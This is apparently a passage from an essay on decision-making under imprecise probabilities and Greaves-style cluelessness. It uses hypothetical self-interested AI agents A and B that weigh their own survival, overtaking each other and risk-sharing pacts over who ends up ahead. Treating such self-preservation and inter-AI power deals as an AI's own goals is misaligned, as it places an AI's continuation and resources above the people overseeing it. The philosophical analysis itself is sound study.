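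Comparing options in pairs can fail to rule out an option that is never the best. Suppose a fourth option yields 7.5 if A is strong and loses 10.5 if A is weak. It beats the reversible project at 5% and the irreversible one at 40%, so no single option beats it throughout the range. Yet at every probability, one of those two projects is better. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, excludes the fourth option because it permits only options that are best for at least one probability in the set.

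A can still learn when its beliefs are imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard method, which is to update every probability in the set on the new evidence. Suppose A observes something four times as likely if it is going to be weak as if it is going to be strong. Its range for the probability that it will be weak moves from 5–40% to 17–73%. The new range is wider, but A can now reject the irreversible project because the reversible one is better at every probability in that range.

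A defender of precise probabilities might tell A to use the middle of its original range. That figure, 22.5%, favours the reversible project, whereas the best guess of 10% favoured the irreversible one. So the advice to settle on a number helps only to the extent that A has a good reason for choosing that number.

### Greaves on cluelessness

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, asks when this sort of ignorance should trouble someone who cares about the consequences of their acts. Helping an old lady across the road delays a few strangers by seconds. That can change which children people conceive, and the effects of those children's lives will probably outweigh the help. We can't expect these effects to cancel out, because the total of many random effects tends to grow in size. But any unforeseeable effect of helping her, such as the rise of a dictator, could just as plausibly result from not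 helping her, so these effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls these cases simple and thinks our ignorance in them is harmless.

In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be better than the alternative's, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is paying for bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the future population, and one can reasonably argue that a larger population would be good or that it would be bad. A would face a complex case if it considered sharing its research with B, which might make B more willing to protect A later but also more likely to overtake it. These effects aren't symmetric, so A can't assume that they cancel out. A's selfishness doesn't change this, since Greaves notes that the problem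 has the same structure for someone who cares only about their own family.

Greaves explores complex cases using sets of probabilities. The rule that permitted both of A's projects makes the choice between them arbitrary. She thinks this doesn't capture the discomfort of choosing in such cases, because people don't mind choosing arbitrarily between two options they know are equally good. A stricter rule forbids any act that another act beats at even one probability in the set, so it forbids all three of A's original options. Greaves prefers the view that it is indeterminate which of the competing acts are permissible. That may describe the discomfort better, but it doesn't help A choose.

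She is also unsure how deep the problem is. She accepts that the right answer may simply be to settle on precise probabilities and maximise expected value. People choose jobs and degree courses on similarly inconclusive arguments, mostly without becoming paralysed.

In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) models cluelessness without imprecise probabilities and still concludes that standard decision theory can't handle it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

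Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, offer a more practical reply. They distinguish making the right decision from deciding reasonably, and argue that clueless agents can reasonably rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. A forum post, *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, asks why rules that worked locally should also work for the far future. This objection is serious for A, whose rules come from experience of agents that self-improvement will soon replace. It matters less for decisions that A will revisit in a month, because A can then check how well the rule worked.

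### When waiting forfeits the bargain

An agent that expects to know more later usually has a reason to postpone irreversible commitments. An agreement to share risk is an exception, because its value comes from what the agents don't yet know. Suppose A and B have even odds and logarithmic returns, and a public forecast will arrive before they sign. The forecast is equally likely to favour either of them, and they will then split any remaining gain from a deal equally. The table shows how many guaranteed units each would consider as good as waiting.

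| What A and B do | Value to each |
|---|---|
| Sign an even split now | 5,000 |
| Wait for a forecast that gives one of them a 90% chance | 4,587 |
| Wait for a forecast that gives one of them a 99% chance | 2,052 |
| Wait until they know who will win | 100 |

Each of them loses about 8% by waiting for a rough forecast, which may be worthwhile if they also learn how to write a better agreement. If they wait for certainty, they lose almost everything. Even a forecast that only A can see might prevent a deal, because if A then offers an even split, B may suspect that A expects to lose.

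Supporting a protective rule as insurance has the same timing problem. A can leave many decisions to its successor, but it has to decide whether to support the rule while it is still uncertain about its future standing.

Forethought warns that agents might commit to enormous deals before they are wise enough to do so. Its suggested safeguards include limits on how much of their future resources agents can stake, and ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived when made. A limit may sacrifice little of a deal's benefit, because most of that benefit comes from making sure that the loser isn't left with almost nothing. Suppose A and B agree to share only a tenth of the 10,000 units equally, and the winner takes the rest. The loser then gets 500 and the winner 9,500. Beforehand, each would value that prospect as much as a guaranteed 2,179 units. Sharing half the units equally would be worth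 4,330.

A clause that voids the pact would have to exclude news about who is ahead as a trigger. If A can leave after learning that it has won, the pact gives B no insurance. The clause could cover mistakes that both sides made when they signed, such as badly misjudging how much hardware a successor needs to survive.
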